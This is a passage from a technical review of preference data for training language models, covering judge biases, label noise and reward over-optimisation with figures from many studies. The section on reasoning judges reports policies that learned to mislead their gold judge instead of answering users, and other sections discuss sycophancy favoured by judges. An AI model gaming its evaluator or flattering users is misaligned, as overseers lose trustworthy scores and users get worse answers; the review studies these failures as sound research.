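The researchers looked for the cause in 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one completion had a list, that completion was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%, which corresponds to a reward lead of only 0.18 points. That seems too small to explain the reward models' strong preference for jargon, so the labels may not be its only source.

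Prompted language models had some of the same biases. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Using them as judges would put that preference into the labels.

### Judges that favour their own writing

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to pick its own completions over equally good ones from other models. It matters when the judge is one of several models generating the completions. In a recipe like NVIDIA's, where one model writes both completions and then judges them, self-preference can't favour either one.

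A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better, so its win rate for them doesn't isolate self-preference. To control for quality, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, collected answers from 20 models to 100 prompts, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score them, and kept pairs whose average scores differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with similarly scored answers from other models, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers measured self-preference as the share of pairs in which a model picked its own answer both times, minus a baseline from pairs of other models' answers.

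Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest self-preference, picking its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured other models' answers most strongly, picking its own both times in 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2%.

The researchers intended the baseline to remove general style preferences, but it can't fully do so. In a pair of other models' answers, either answer can serve as the target, so a preference for short answers averages out of the baseline. If the judge also writes short answers, that preference still counts as self-preference. Whether the judge favors its own answers or only their style, its completions win too often in the dataset.

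A self-preference score near zero doesn't prove that a judge is fair. Llama-3.2-3B scored −0.001, but its verdicts almost always changed when the order of the answers changed. It picked its own answer in both orders only 0.7% of the time, and its baseline was just as low.

Yang and colleagues asked the judge for separate verdicts on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% in strongly biased models. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) instead explores changing the style of the responses and changing the data used in the judge's post-training.

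### When the judge is related to the policy

Preference leakage is the advantage a policy gets when its judge is related to the model that generated its training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They trained a separate copy of a smaller model on each set of answers, then had the large models judge the copies against each other.

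The leakage score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. If each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge's student 40%, the average is 50% and the leakage score is 20%.

The table gives results for two Mistral-7B students, one linked to a GPT model and the other to a Gemini model. Each score is an average over AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

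| Link between the judge and the student's training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the answers | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them, for the same prompts | 19.3% |
| The same, for different prompts | 22.3% |
| A model from the judge's own series wrote them | 8.9% |
| A model from another series in the judge's family wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge only labelled pairs for DPO | 5.2% |

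The last row is the closest to ordinary preference data. The policy wrote both completions in each pair, so the judge could influence it only through the labels. The effect was much smaller than when the policy imitated the judge's own text, though this result comes from one pair of judges and one small model. Leakage also doesn't always occur. The comparison between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 gave a score of −0.1%, even though each model had written its student's training answers.

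The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier identified which of the three students wrote each answer with 82.4% accuracy. Rewriting the answers to remove their style reduced leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. A judge can therefore respond to a familiar style without being able to identify the author.

A builder should test the finished policy with a judge from a different model family than the judge that labelled its data. Telling the judge to be fair is unlikely to be enough. In a test on human-labelled pairs, GPT-4 wrongly favoured related models 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly favoured others. The difference was 18.3 points after changing the prompt, but adjusting the judge's scores with a held-out set of examples reduced it to 7.3.

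### Judges disagree about citations

Using a judge from another model family may only replace one bias with another. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) studied 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions, judged by 102 researchers and by four language models. They used a regression to separate the effect of each feature, including length and content, from the others.

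The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when its lead over the other answer on a feature grows by one standard deviation.

| Judge | More varied sources | More citations |
|---|---|---|
| People | +1.8 | −3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | Not significant |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 | Not significant |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | +7.0 | −12.8 |

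All four models gave more weight to varied sources than people did, so combining their votes would not remove that bias. The models differed much more in how they weighted the number of citations, so a policy trained on Skywork's labels might learn to cite sparingly, while one trained on Gemma's might not. These findings are correlations, and the models, unlike the people, could not open the sources.

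In a second dataset of 169 pairs, people penalised answers whose citations did not match their reference lists, but the models showed no comparable penalty. Hou and colleagues then corrupted the reference lists in these answers. All four models became less favourable when publication years were wrong, but wrong past years hurt an answer more than impossible future years. The models apparently reacted to the changes without checking whether the references were plausible.

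### Identical labels, different reward models

Some of a reward model's values come from its pretrained base model and survive preference training, so a biased reward model doesn't always mean that the judge was biased.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. An earlier study had found that one developer's Llama-based reward model scored versions of "Freedom" highest, while the same developer's Gemma-based one preferred "Love", although both had been trained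 on the same preference data.

The original language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words. To test whether preference data would remove it, the researchers trained new reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical pairs and settings. The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. When the researchers varied the number of pairs, it took about 100,000 to largely close the gap between Llama and Gemma. A Qwen-based reward model still differed from both after that many.

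These tests cover one-word answers and a few values, so they don't show how much the inherited difference would change a long answer. The results fit the way reward models learn. Preference pairs correct the scores of the kinds of text they compare, and where the pairs provide no evidence, a reward model has to rely on what it learned earlier. A builder can look for inherited biases by training two reward models from different families on the same labels. A bias that appears in only one of them is unlikely to come from the judge alone.

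### Adding human labels to a judge's

A builder with a few trusted human labels can use them to calibrate a judge, so that its stated probabilities match human choices on average. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, show that this calibration can fail when the builder selects which pairs to label. Suppose a judge overrates lists by 10 points in coding answers and underrates them by 10 points in essays. The errors cancel if the two kinds of pair are equally common. If active selection makes 80% of the pairs coding answers, the judge overrates lists by 6 points on average.

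Their method estimates human preferences and the judge's deviations from them together. It gives priority to pairs whose labels can separate the two. In the simplest case, with one number for the human reward and one for the judge's deviation, the useful information about the reward is

A − C²/D

Here A is the information the labels seem to give about the human reward, D is the information they give about the judge's deviation, and C measures the overlap between the two. If A and D are both 1 and C is 0.9, only 0.19 of A remains. The method also gives more weight to errors that would change the policy.

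The researchers tested it on archived comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. They used 17 judges and combined 32 to 512 human labels with 256 to 1,024 judge labels. Regret, reported in thousandths, measures how far the policy implied by the learned reward is from one based on a larger set of human preferences. Accuracy is the share of new human choices that the reward predicts correctly.

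| Labels added to the starting model | Regret | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| Human only | 18.25 | 56.84% |
| Human and judge, random pairs | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Human and judge, selected without allowing for the overlap | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| Human and judge, new method | 1.99 | 58.27% |

The new method had 29.1% lower regret than the matching method that ignores the overlap, but its accuracy was only 0.05 points higher than with random pairs. The practical benefit is uncertain because nobody trained a language model on the results. Using only a small set of human labels made the reward worse than before, probably because the labels were too noisy.

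The method also needed 8,575 earlier pairs with both human and judge labels to learn how the judges deviate, and the budgets above don't include them. In simulations with little such data, the simpler selection method did better. All the methods that used judge labels corrected for these deviations, so the test doesn't show how much damage uncorrected labels would have done.

### Scoring with a written rubric

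An ordinary reward model outputs a score without an explanation. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a rubric of 329 items, based on Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave. A language model scores a completion on each relevant item, and the reward is a weighted sum of those scores. The researchers estimated the weights from rankings by language models and used 89 of the items in their experiments.

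This lets a developer see some biases and correct them directly. When Gemma ranked the completions, sycophancy received a positive weight, even though Gemma's instructions were based on a document that discourages it. The researchers changed the weight to a penalty, which made the trained policies' ratings of a text depend less on whether the user claimed to like or dislike it.

A rubric can also keep out a bias that its items can't represent. The researchers flipped increasing numbers of labels to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Policies trained with ordinary reward models gave more stereotyped recommendations as the number of flipped labels grew, and the bias spread to film recommendations. With the rubric, the level of stereotyping changed little. One item measured whether a model treated men and women differently, but none recorded which group benefited, so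 the flipped labels could do little to make the reward favour the stereotype.

How well a rubric protects against judge bias depends on its items and on the model that scores them. A judge that favours its own style may also give that style higher marks for clarity. The researchers trained each policy to imitate the highest-scoring completion from a fixed set, which optimises the reward less strongly than reinforcement learning does. They leave open whether a policy trained with stronger optimisation would learn to exploit the rubric.

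### Correcting one bias can increase another

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the five biases they studied by adding training data. They took pairs in which neither completion had a given feature, added the feature to the rejected one and trained the reward models on the new pairs. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their RewardBench scores changed little. The improvement came mainly from vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists, where the models had already matched people fairly well, and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Always penalising a feature can overcorrect when people sometimes want it.

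Correcting for one feature can also make a policy rely more on another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. They ran each setting four times.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
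| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with free-form answers | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy became more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA. Its stated confidence also became a poorer guide to whether an answer was right. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes.

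The researchers' explanation is that a length penalty discourages expressions of doubt, while reward models tend to favour confident answers. At the strongest setting, the penalty deducted 8 points per 100 tokens, so a 20-token warning about uncertainty would lower an answer's score by 1.6 points. This explanation accounts for the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy. Accuracy may also have fallen because shorter answers left the policy fewer tokens to work out the facts, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

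Testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of completions can't rule out this kind of substitution. Lamparth and colleagues prove that identical results on such a test are compatible with a successful correction, a new bias or a fall in true quality, depending on which policy the developer then trains. They retested one published length correction, which reduced the average correlation between reward and length across prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter ones, and for three of them this correlation was stronger than the original. Of 30 published works on correcting such biases, none reported enough evidence that it had removed a bias without creating another.

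They recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-N or a short training run, starting from at least two different policies. The developer should then measure the correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy of the resulting answers. Even this test can detect a new bias only in the features the developer chose to measure.

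## Label noise, judge choice and over-optimisation

A biased judge pushes the policy in an identifiable direction, such as towards lists or flattery. Random labelling errors have no direction, so they largely cancel out in a large dataset when the reward model only has to rank ordinary answers. They do more harm when the policy is heavily optimised against the reward model. The best evidence for this comes from experiments with a gold judge, where researchers know exactly which labels are wrong.

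### A gold judge with perfect labels

Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as their gold judge. It scored pairs of completions generated by a policy, and the higher-scoring completion was always labelled as chosen. This produced 100,000 comparisons with no label noise. The researchers held out 10% for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty.

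The gold score rose and then fell, even though every label was right. Let d be the square root of the KL between the optimised policy and the starting one. The gain in gold score then follows

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b × log d)

The coefficient a measures how quickly the gold score rises at first, and b measures how strongly further optimisation reduces that gain. Both depend on the proxy and on the method. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

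The slope of the best-of-n curve is a − 2bd, which reaches zero at d = a/(2b). The gain therefore peaks at a²/(4b), where the KL is a²/(4b²), and falls back to zero at four times that KL.

Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25. The gold score peaks at d = 2 with a gain of 1, and the KL of 4 corresponds to picking the best of about 147 completions. If b doubles to 0.5, the peak gain halves and the optimal number of completions drops to about 6. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), so the position of that peak is also very sensitive to b.

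Larger proxies had a smaller b and a higher peak. Training on more comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than guessing. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL as a smaller policy's. PPO used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe KL for one method is a poor guide to a safe KL for the other.

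### Why quality falls when every label is right

The simplest model of a flawed proxy adds random error to the gold score. If the errors are independent of quality and both follow bell curves, each extra point of proxy score brings, on average, this many points of gold score:

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error))

With equal variances, half of any lead in proxy score is error, but this error alone never makes the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the observed fall mainly to optimisation producing completions unlike those on which the proxy was trained. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

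*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small numerical example of the same pattern. A model can give five answers, and the proxy overrates two poor ones, which initially have probabilities of 3.5% and 0.5%. The average true reward starts at 0.31. As the batch size increases, selecting the sample with the highest proxy score first raises the average to about 0.68, because most selected answers are still good. The average then falls towards 0.10 as the rarest answer is selected more often. That answer appears in only 8% of batches of 16 samples, but in 99% of batches of 1,000.

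In a second version, the proxy overrates the most common answer instead, and the true reward falls from the start. A builder would notice that error quickly, and ordinary sampling would supply plenty of comparisons to correct it, but a hundred pairs would contain the 0.5% answer only about once.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured the effect in a language model. They classed a response as outside the proxy reward model's training data if it contained any token that the data did not support given the preceding text. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons for responses within the data, but only 58.1% for responses outside it, compared with 50% for random guessing. The share of outside responses grew during training, so the policy was increasingly optimised on responses that the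 proxy scored less reliably.

Gao and colleagues point out that a gold-judge experiment also misses over-optimisation caused by the gold model's own mistakes, because it treats that model's scores as the truth. If the gold model overrates confident answers, the proxy learns to do the same, the policy becomes more confident, and the gold score rises. The measured decline in gold score comes only from the proxy's failure to imitate the gold model. A judge's mistakes can also go undetected outside the laboratory, whenever a builder uses one model both to label the data and to evaluate the finished policy.

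### AlpacaFarm's three sets of labels

In 2023, Dubois and colleagues built AlpacaFarm to simulate human labelling cheaply and to reproduce RLHF's failures as well as its successes. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 10,000 example answers, then sampled pairs of completions at temperature 1.0 for another 10,000 instructions. Three kinds of judge labelled the pairs.

The first judge was a group of 16 crowdworkers, chosen from 34 because they agreed with the researchers on more than 70% of test questions. The second was a pool of 13 simulated annotators, which combined GPT-4, ChatGPT and an older OpenAI model with different prompts. The researchers then replaced half of the pool's labels with coin tosses, which flipped 25% of all its labels. The third judge was GPT-4 with a single prompt at a temperature of 0.

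For each judge, the researchers measured how often one label differed from the majority of three others from the same source. They call this the annotator's variance. The last column of the table shows how often people preferred the PPO policy trained on each set of labels to Davinci003, an OpenAI model.

| Labels | Variance | Over-optimisation observed | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | Yes | 55% |
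| 13 simulated annotators, 25% flipped | 0.43 | Yes | 43% |
| GPT-4, one prompt | 0.10 | No | 50% |

With human labels and with the noisy pool, the win rate rose and then fell as optimisation increased. PPO did best after 40 to 80 steps, and best-of-n did best at about n = 16. With GPT-4's labels, the win rate kept rising, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO. When people judged the policies trained on human labels, they preferred PPO to best-of-n.

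When the researchers tested label flips and judge choice separately, the flips mattered more. Best-of-n kept improving with the 13-annotator pool without flipped labels, but over-optimised with the single GPT-4 prompt once the researchers added flips. Of the flip rates they tried (0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%), 25% was the lowest at which they saw over-optimisation.

The win rates in the table have a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the starting model scored 44%, so training on the noisy pool brought no detectable improvement as judged by people. The noisy pool was the more faithful simulator of the two, but it was the worse source of labels for training a real model.

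Noise alone can't explain the ranking, though, because the crowdworkers contradicted one another far more than GPT-4 contradicted itself, yet people preferred the policy trained on the crowdworkers' labels. The crowdworkers' errors partly cancelled out, while GPT-4's differences from human taste were consistent across its labels.

The absence of a decline with GPT-4's labels may not mean that over-optimisation was absent. GPT-4 was also the evaluator in that comparison, so its own labelling errors would have gone undetected. People judged only one policy trained on its labels, and their ratings might have peaked and then fallen across a series of increasingly optimised policies.

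Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw a decline with perfect labels and the same judge for labelling and evaluation. Proxy size probably explains much of the difference. AlpacaFarm's reward model had 7 billion parameters, more than twice as many as Gao and colleagues' largest proxy, and larger proxies peak later. AlpacaFarm's search also stopped at best-of-1,024, a KL of about 5.9. On this reading, noise makes the peak come earlier.

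### What random flips do to the scores

Suppose people prefer one kind of answer to another with probability p, and a fraction ε of the labels then flips at random. The recorded preference becomes

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

If 25% of labels are flipped at random, a response preferred 95% of the time appears to be preferred 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 72.5% of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to plenty of clean labels would learn a reward margin of log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, but it would learn a margin of log(0.725/0.275) = 0.97 from the flipped labels.

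| True preference | Margin from clean labels | Preference after 25% flips | Margin from flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 55% | 0.20 |
| 73% | 0.99 | 61.5% | 0.47 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 72.5% | 0.97 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 74.5% | 1.07 |

Label noise preserves the order of the responses, since any preference above 50% stays above 50%, but it shrinks the distances between them. Weak preferences lose about half their margin, and strong ones lose more because no recorded preference can exceed 75%. The difference in log-odds between a 95% and a 99% preference shrinks from 1.65 to 0.10.

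*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from comparisons, states that flipping each label independently with probability ε multiplies the average update by 1 − 2ε without making each label less random. At a 25% flip rate the average update halves, so it takes about four times as many comparisons to get the same signal-to-noise ratio. The extra comparisons reduce the noise, but the average update stays half as large.

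A builder who knows the label error rate ε can correct for it by computing p′, the probability of the observed label, from the reward model's p and using p′ in the loss. This correction assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, which is seldom true of real labels.

### Why benchmarks miss the damage

Benchmarks for reward models mostly test whether responses are ranked in the right order, so they detect little of this. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped increasing shares of the labels in four public datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They describe performance as unaffected until 30% to 40% of the labels are wrong. That slightly overstates the result, because with 30% flipped the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, depending on the dataset and model. But the decline was small for so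 much noise. The predicted probabilities also moved towards 0.5, as the formula implies.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similarly gradual decline for an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The model's average RewardBench score was 80.4% with a quarter of the labels randomised, 75.7% with half and 72.2% with three quarters. It fell close to guessing, at 53.2%, only when every label was random.

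A reward model can pass such a test and still fail under optimisation. Suppose one answer in a thousand is bad in an unusual way, and people prefer an ordinary answer to it 95% of the time. The training data contain almost no answers like it, and the reward model overrates it by 2 points. With clean labels, the ordinary answer's true lead of 2.94 shrinks to 0.94, so it still scores higher. With 25% of labels flipped, the lead before this error is only 0.97, so the bad answer scores 1.03 higher.

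A benchmark built from ordinary answers would hardly detect this problem. If the ordinary answers all score about the same, best-of-16 would pick the bad one 1.6% of the time, which is how often it appears among the 16. Best-of-1,024 would pick it 64% of the time.

The example assumes that the 2-point error stays the same size when the labels get noisier. If noise shrank every difference by the same factor, including the mistaken ones, best-of-N would choose the same completions. None of the experiments here separately measures how much noise shrinks the correct and the mistaken differences, so this way of reconciling the results is plausible but not demonstrated.

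In PPO, halving all the scores without changing the KL coefficient also has the same effect as doubling it. The policy then moves less, which gives some protection against over-optimisation until the developer lowers the coefficient to get the reward rising again.

### Which labels are wrong

The effect of a 25% error rate depends on which pairs the judge gets wrong. Uniform flips are as likely on obvious comparisons as on close ones. In the Bradley–Terry model, a judge errs on 45% of pairs with a quality gap of 0.2 but on only 5% of pairs with a gap of 3. The reward-model loss assumes this pattern of errors, so they don't shrink the margins, and with enough data the learned margin equals the true gap.

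Aouad and colleagues used this second kind of noise. They drew each label from the Bradley–Terry probabilities of their gold model, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones, a higher error rate than AlpacaFarm's. With and without noise, the highest gold score that a policy could reach grew roughly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. The curve fitted slightly less closely with noisy labels.

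Their theory gives an upper limit for the gain, whether or not the labels are noisy:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true quality, K is the KL budget, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M, because a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Returns to data are slow, since √log M rises by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

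Real errors probably fit neither model exactly. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) treats the chance of a flip as dependent on the pair's content and tries to learn it.

The 72% agreement between labellers in Stiennon and colleagues' project implies that each labeller was wrong only about 17% of the time. This also calls into question the usual justification for flipping 25% of labels, which is that human labellers disagree on a quarter of pairs or more. AlpacaFarm reported no over-optimisation at a similar flip rate of 17.5%, but Stiennon and colleagues did see it with human labellers. Uniform random flips are therefore unlikely to fully explain over-optimisation.

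### How noisy public datasets are

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the label noise in five public datasets with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels likely to be wrong.

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.1% |
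| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

The highest figures are hard to accept as rates of random error. If 47.8% of labels were random flips, a 95% preference would look like 52%, and the dataset would be nearly useless. The method also works on single completions with individual scores, so in a dataset of pairs, a good answer that lost to a better one may look mislabelled. It will also flag many labels in a dataset whose labels are hard to predict, whether or not those labels are wrong. The table is better evidence that datasets differ greatly than it is of how many errors each contains.

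UltraFeedback's low figure doesn't prove that its labels are good, either, because a consistently biased judge attracts few flags.

### Several reward models instead of one

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models, with clean labels and with 25% flips. The gold judge was AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter reward model of human preferences, and the policy had 1.4 billion parameters. In place of one proxy they trained five on the same data, differing only in their random seeds, and combined the scores in three ways:

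- the mean of the five scores;
- the lowest of the five;
- the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance among the five.

Suppose the five models score an ordinary answer 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and an odd one 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 4.0. The odd answer has the higher mean (1.1 against 1.0) because one model scores it far too high. It ranks below the ordinary answer if we use the lowest score (0.2 against 0.9) or subtract half the variance from the mean (0.04 against about 1.0).

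The best-of-n experiment used up to 12,500 completions and proxies of 44 million parameters. The two cautious methods showed no over-optimisation with either set of labels, but taking the mean did not prevent it when the labels were noisy. Ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single proxy by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The second percentage is larger partly because noise lowers the baseline score, but it also fits the idea that noisy labels leave a reward model with more errors specific to its own training run.

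PPO still over-optimised somewhat against the cautious ensembles. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped this without noticeably reducing performance. With a single proxy and flipped labels, stopping over-optimisation required a coefficient of 0.2, and the policy improved much less.

An ensemble can detect only errors on which its members disagree. Five models trained on the same labels will share any bias the judge has, and may all make the same mistake on unfamiliar text.

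### Collecting new comparisons during training

Another remedy is to stop before the peak, have the current policy write new completions, label them and train a new proxy. This supplies comparisons in the region to which the policy has just moved. Gao and colleagues worked out what their reinforcement-learning formula predicts if the total distance d is split into k equal rounds and the coefficients stay the same:

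R = d(a − b × log d + b × log k)

The gain over a single round is b × d × log k. The term with a does not change, so the extra rounds do not recover the effort lost to ordinary random error. The formula must fail at some point, since it implies that ever shorter rounds would bring unlimited improvement.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds of RLHF in AlpacaFarm. Over-optimisation tended to decrease from one round to the next as the reward models came closer to the true preferences. With some ways of starting each round, however, a policy that had over-optimised early often failed to recover. Dataset builders may get more value from the same labelling budget by keeping part of it for completions generated in later rounds.

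### Judges that reason before scoring

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) varied the kind of proxy judge while keeping the gold judge fixed. The gold judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored completions from 0 to 9 after long reasoning at a temperature of 0. The proxy judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, trained on the gold judge's scores for completions to Tülu 3 prompts. Some gave a score straight away, while others first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and then improved through reinforcement learning. Each proxy judge then supplied the reward for training policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps.

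All the policies trained with non-reasoning judges over-optimised severely. Their scores from the training judge approached the maximum of 9 while their scores from the gold judge fell. A larger judge delayed the decline and raised the peak gold score, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the decline, and neither did a KL penalty. Label noise is very unlikely to be the cause, because the labels came from a single, nearly deterministic source.

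With the reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the policies had learned to mislead the gold judge instead of doing what users asked. The Llama policy did this in all 100 answers they inspected. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to counter the behaviour did not stop it. The Llama policy also won about 90% of its comparisons on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, which GPT-4.1 judged, and ranked above several far more capable models.

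For each judge, the table shows its agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set and the gold score of the policies trained on its labels. An agreement of 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's written criteria | 89.7 | Falls |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Falls |
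| 4B, reasoning learned by imitation | 85.9 | Rises |
| 8B, reasoning learned by imitation | 89.3 | Rises |

Neither a judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set nor its accuracy on other static benchmarks predicted what happened in training. The 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge no more often than the 8-billion-parameter one trained without the gold judge's reasoning, yet the policies trained with them had opposite outcomes. Judges trained to reason for about 40 tokens led to more severe over-optimisation than those that used about 200, and those that used nearly 1,000 led to the best results under the gold judge.

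One interpretation is that a small judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning picks up its weaknesses as well as its skill. A policy that exploits a weakness in the small judge then exploits the gold judge too, and the gold score rises. With a poorer imitation, the policy exploits errors that the gold judge doesn't share, so the decline is visible in the gold score. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly. In any gold-judge experiment, though, a rising gold score indicates better answers only if the gold judge stays reliable under the same optimisation. Here it didn't, and this was discovered only when people read the answers.

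### Over-optimisation in DPO

DPO has no separate proxy whose score can keep rising, so researchers look for a win rate that rises and then falls as the policy moves away from its starting point. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports this pattern for DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation data, at seven strengths of the KL constraint, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

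With weak constraints, the policies often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised almost at once, while the 6.9-billion one was less prone to it. IPO, whose loss targets a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one, was the least affected. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fit the win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic in KL, though a quadratic in d fit equally well.

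The policies' training statistics were little help in predicting the decline. For DPO and SLiC, how accurately the implicit reward ranked the pairs had almost no relation to the quality of the policy's summaries, and Curci and colleagues later found much the same with fixed pairs of generators. Correcting the loss for length changed the course of the decline but did not prevent it. A developer therefore has to save several checkpoints during the first pass and compare their answers.

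The decline probably occurs because the loss allows the policy to put more probability on poor text that appears in no pair. Wrong labels could make this worse, but the study did not vary them. People labelled the summaries and GPT-4 evaluated the policies, so some of the decline may also reflect differences in how they judge summaries.

Adjusting the KL penalty during training may help. In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a DPO variant that does this reached a higher peak than ordinary DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

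### Temperature and token limits remain untested

None of the studies cited here tests how the sampling temperature or token limit of the preference data affects over-optimisation. Aouad and colleagues and Dubois and colleagues each generated all their pairs at a temperature of 1. Liu and colleagues sampled rollouts of up to 2,048 tokens at a temperature of 0.7 during policy training, but those settings did not apply to the data used to train the judges.

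*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proves that an optimal temperature exists when choosing among several samples by reward. This temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the highest-scoring sample, and favouring it too strongly amplifies the reward model's errors. It is separate from the temperature used to generate the samples, so the result doesn't show which sampling temperature is best.

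Raising the sampling temperature could help or hurt. It would put more unusual answers into the data, which might correct some of the reward model's errors that a policy would otherwise exploit, unless most of those answers were broken text.

A researcher could sample pairs from one policy at temperatures of 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0, have the same gold judge label equal numbers of them, and train one proxy on each set. Every proxy would then choose from the same large pool of new completions, so the proxies would differ only in their training data. Fitting a and b to each curve would show whether temperature moves the peak. Repeating this with copies of the pairs truncated at several lengths would test the effect of the token limit. People should also read some of the selected answers, since the gold judge's scores don't reveal its own mistakes.
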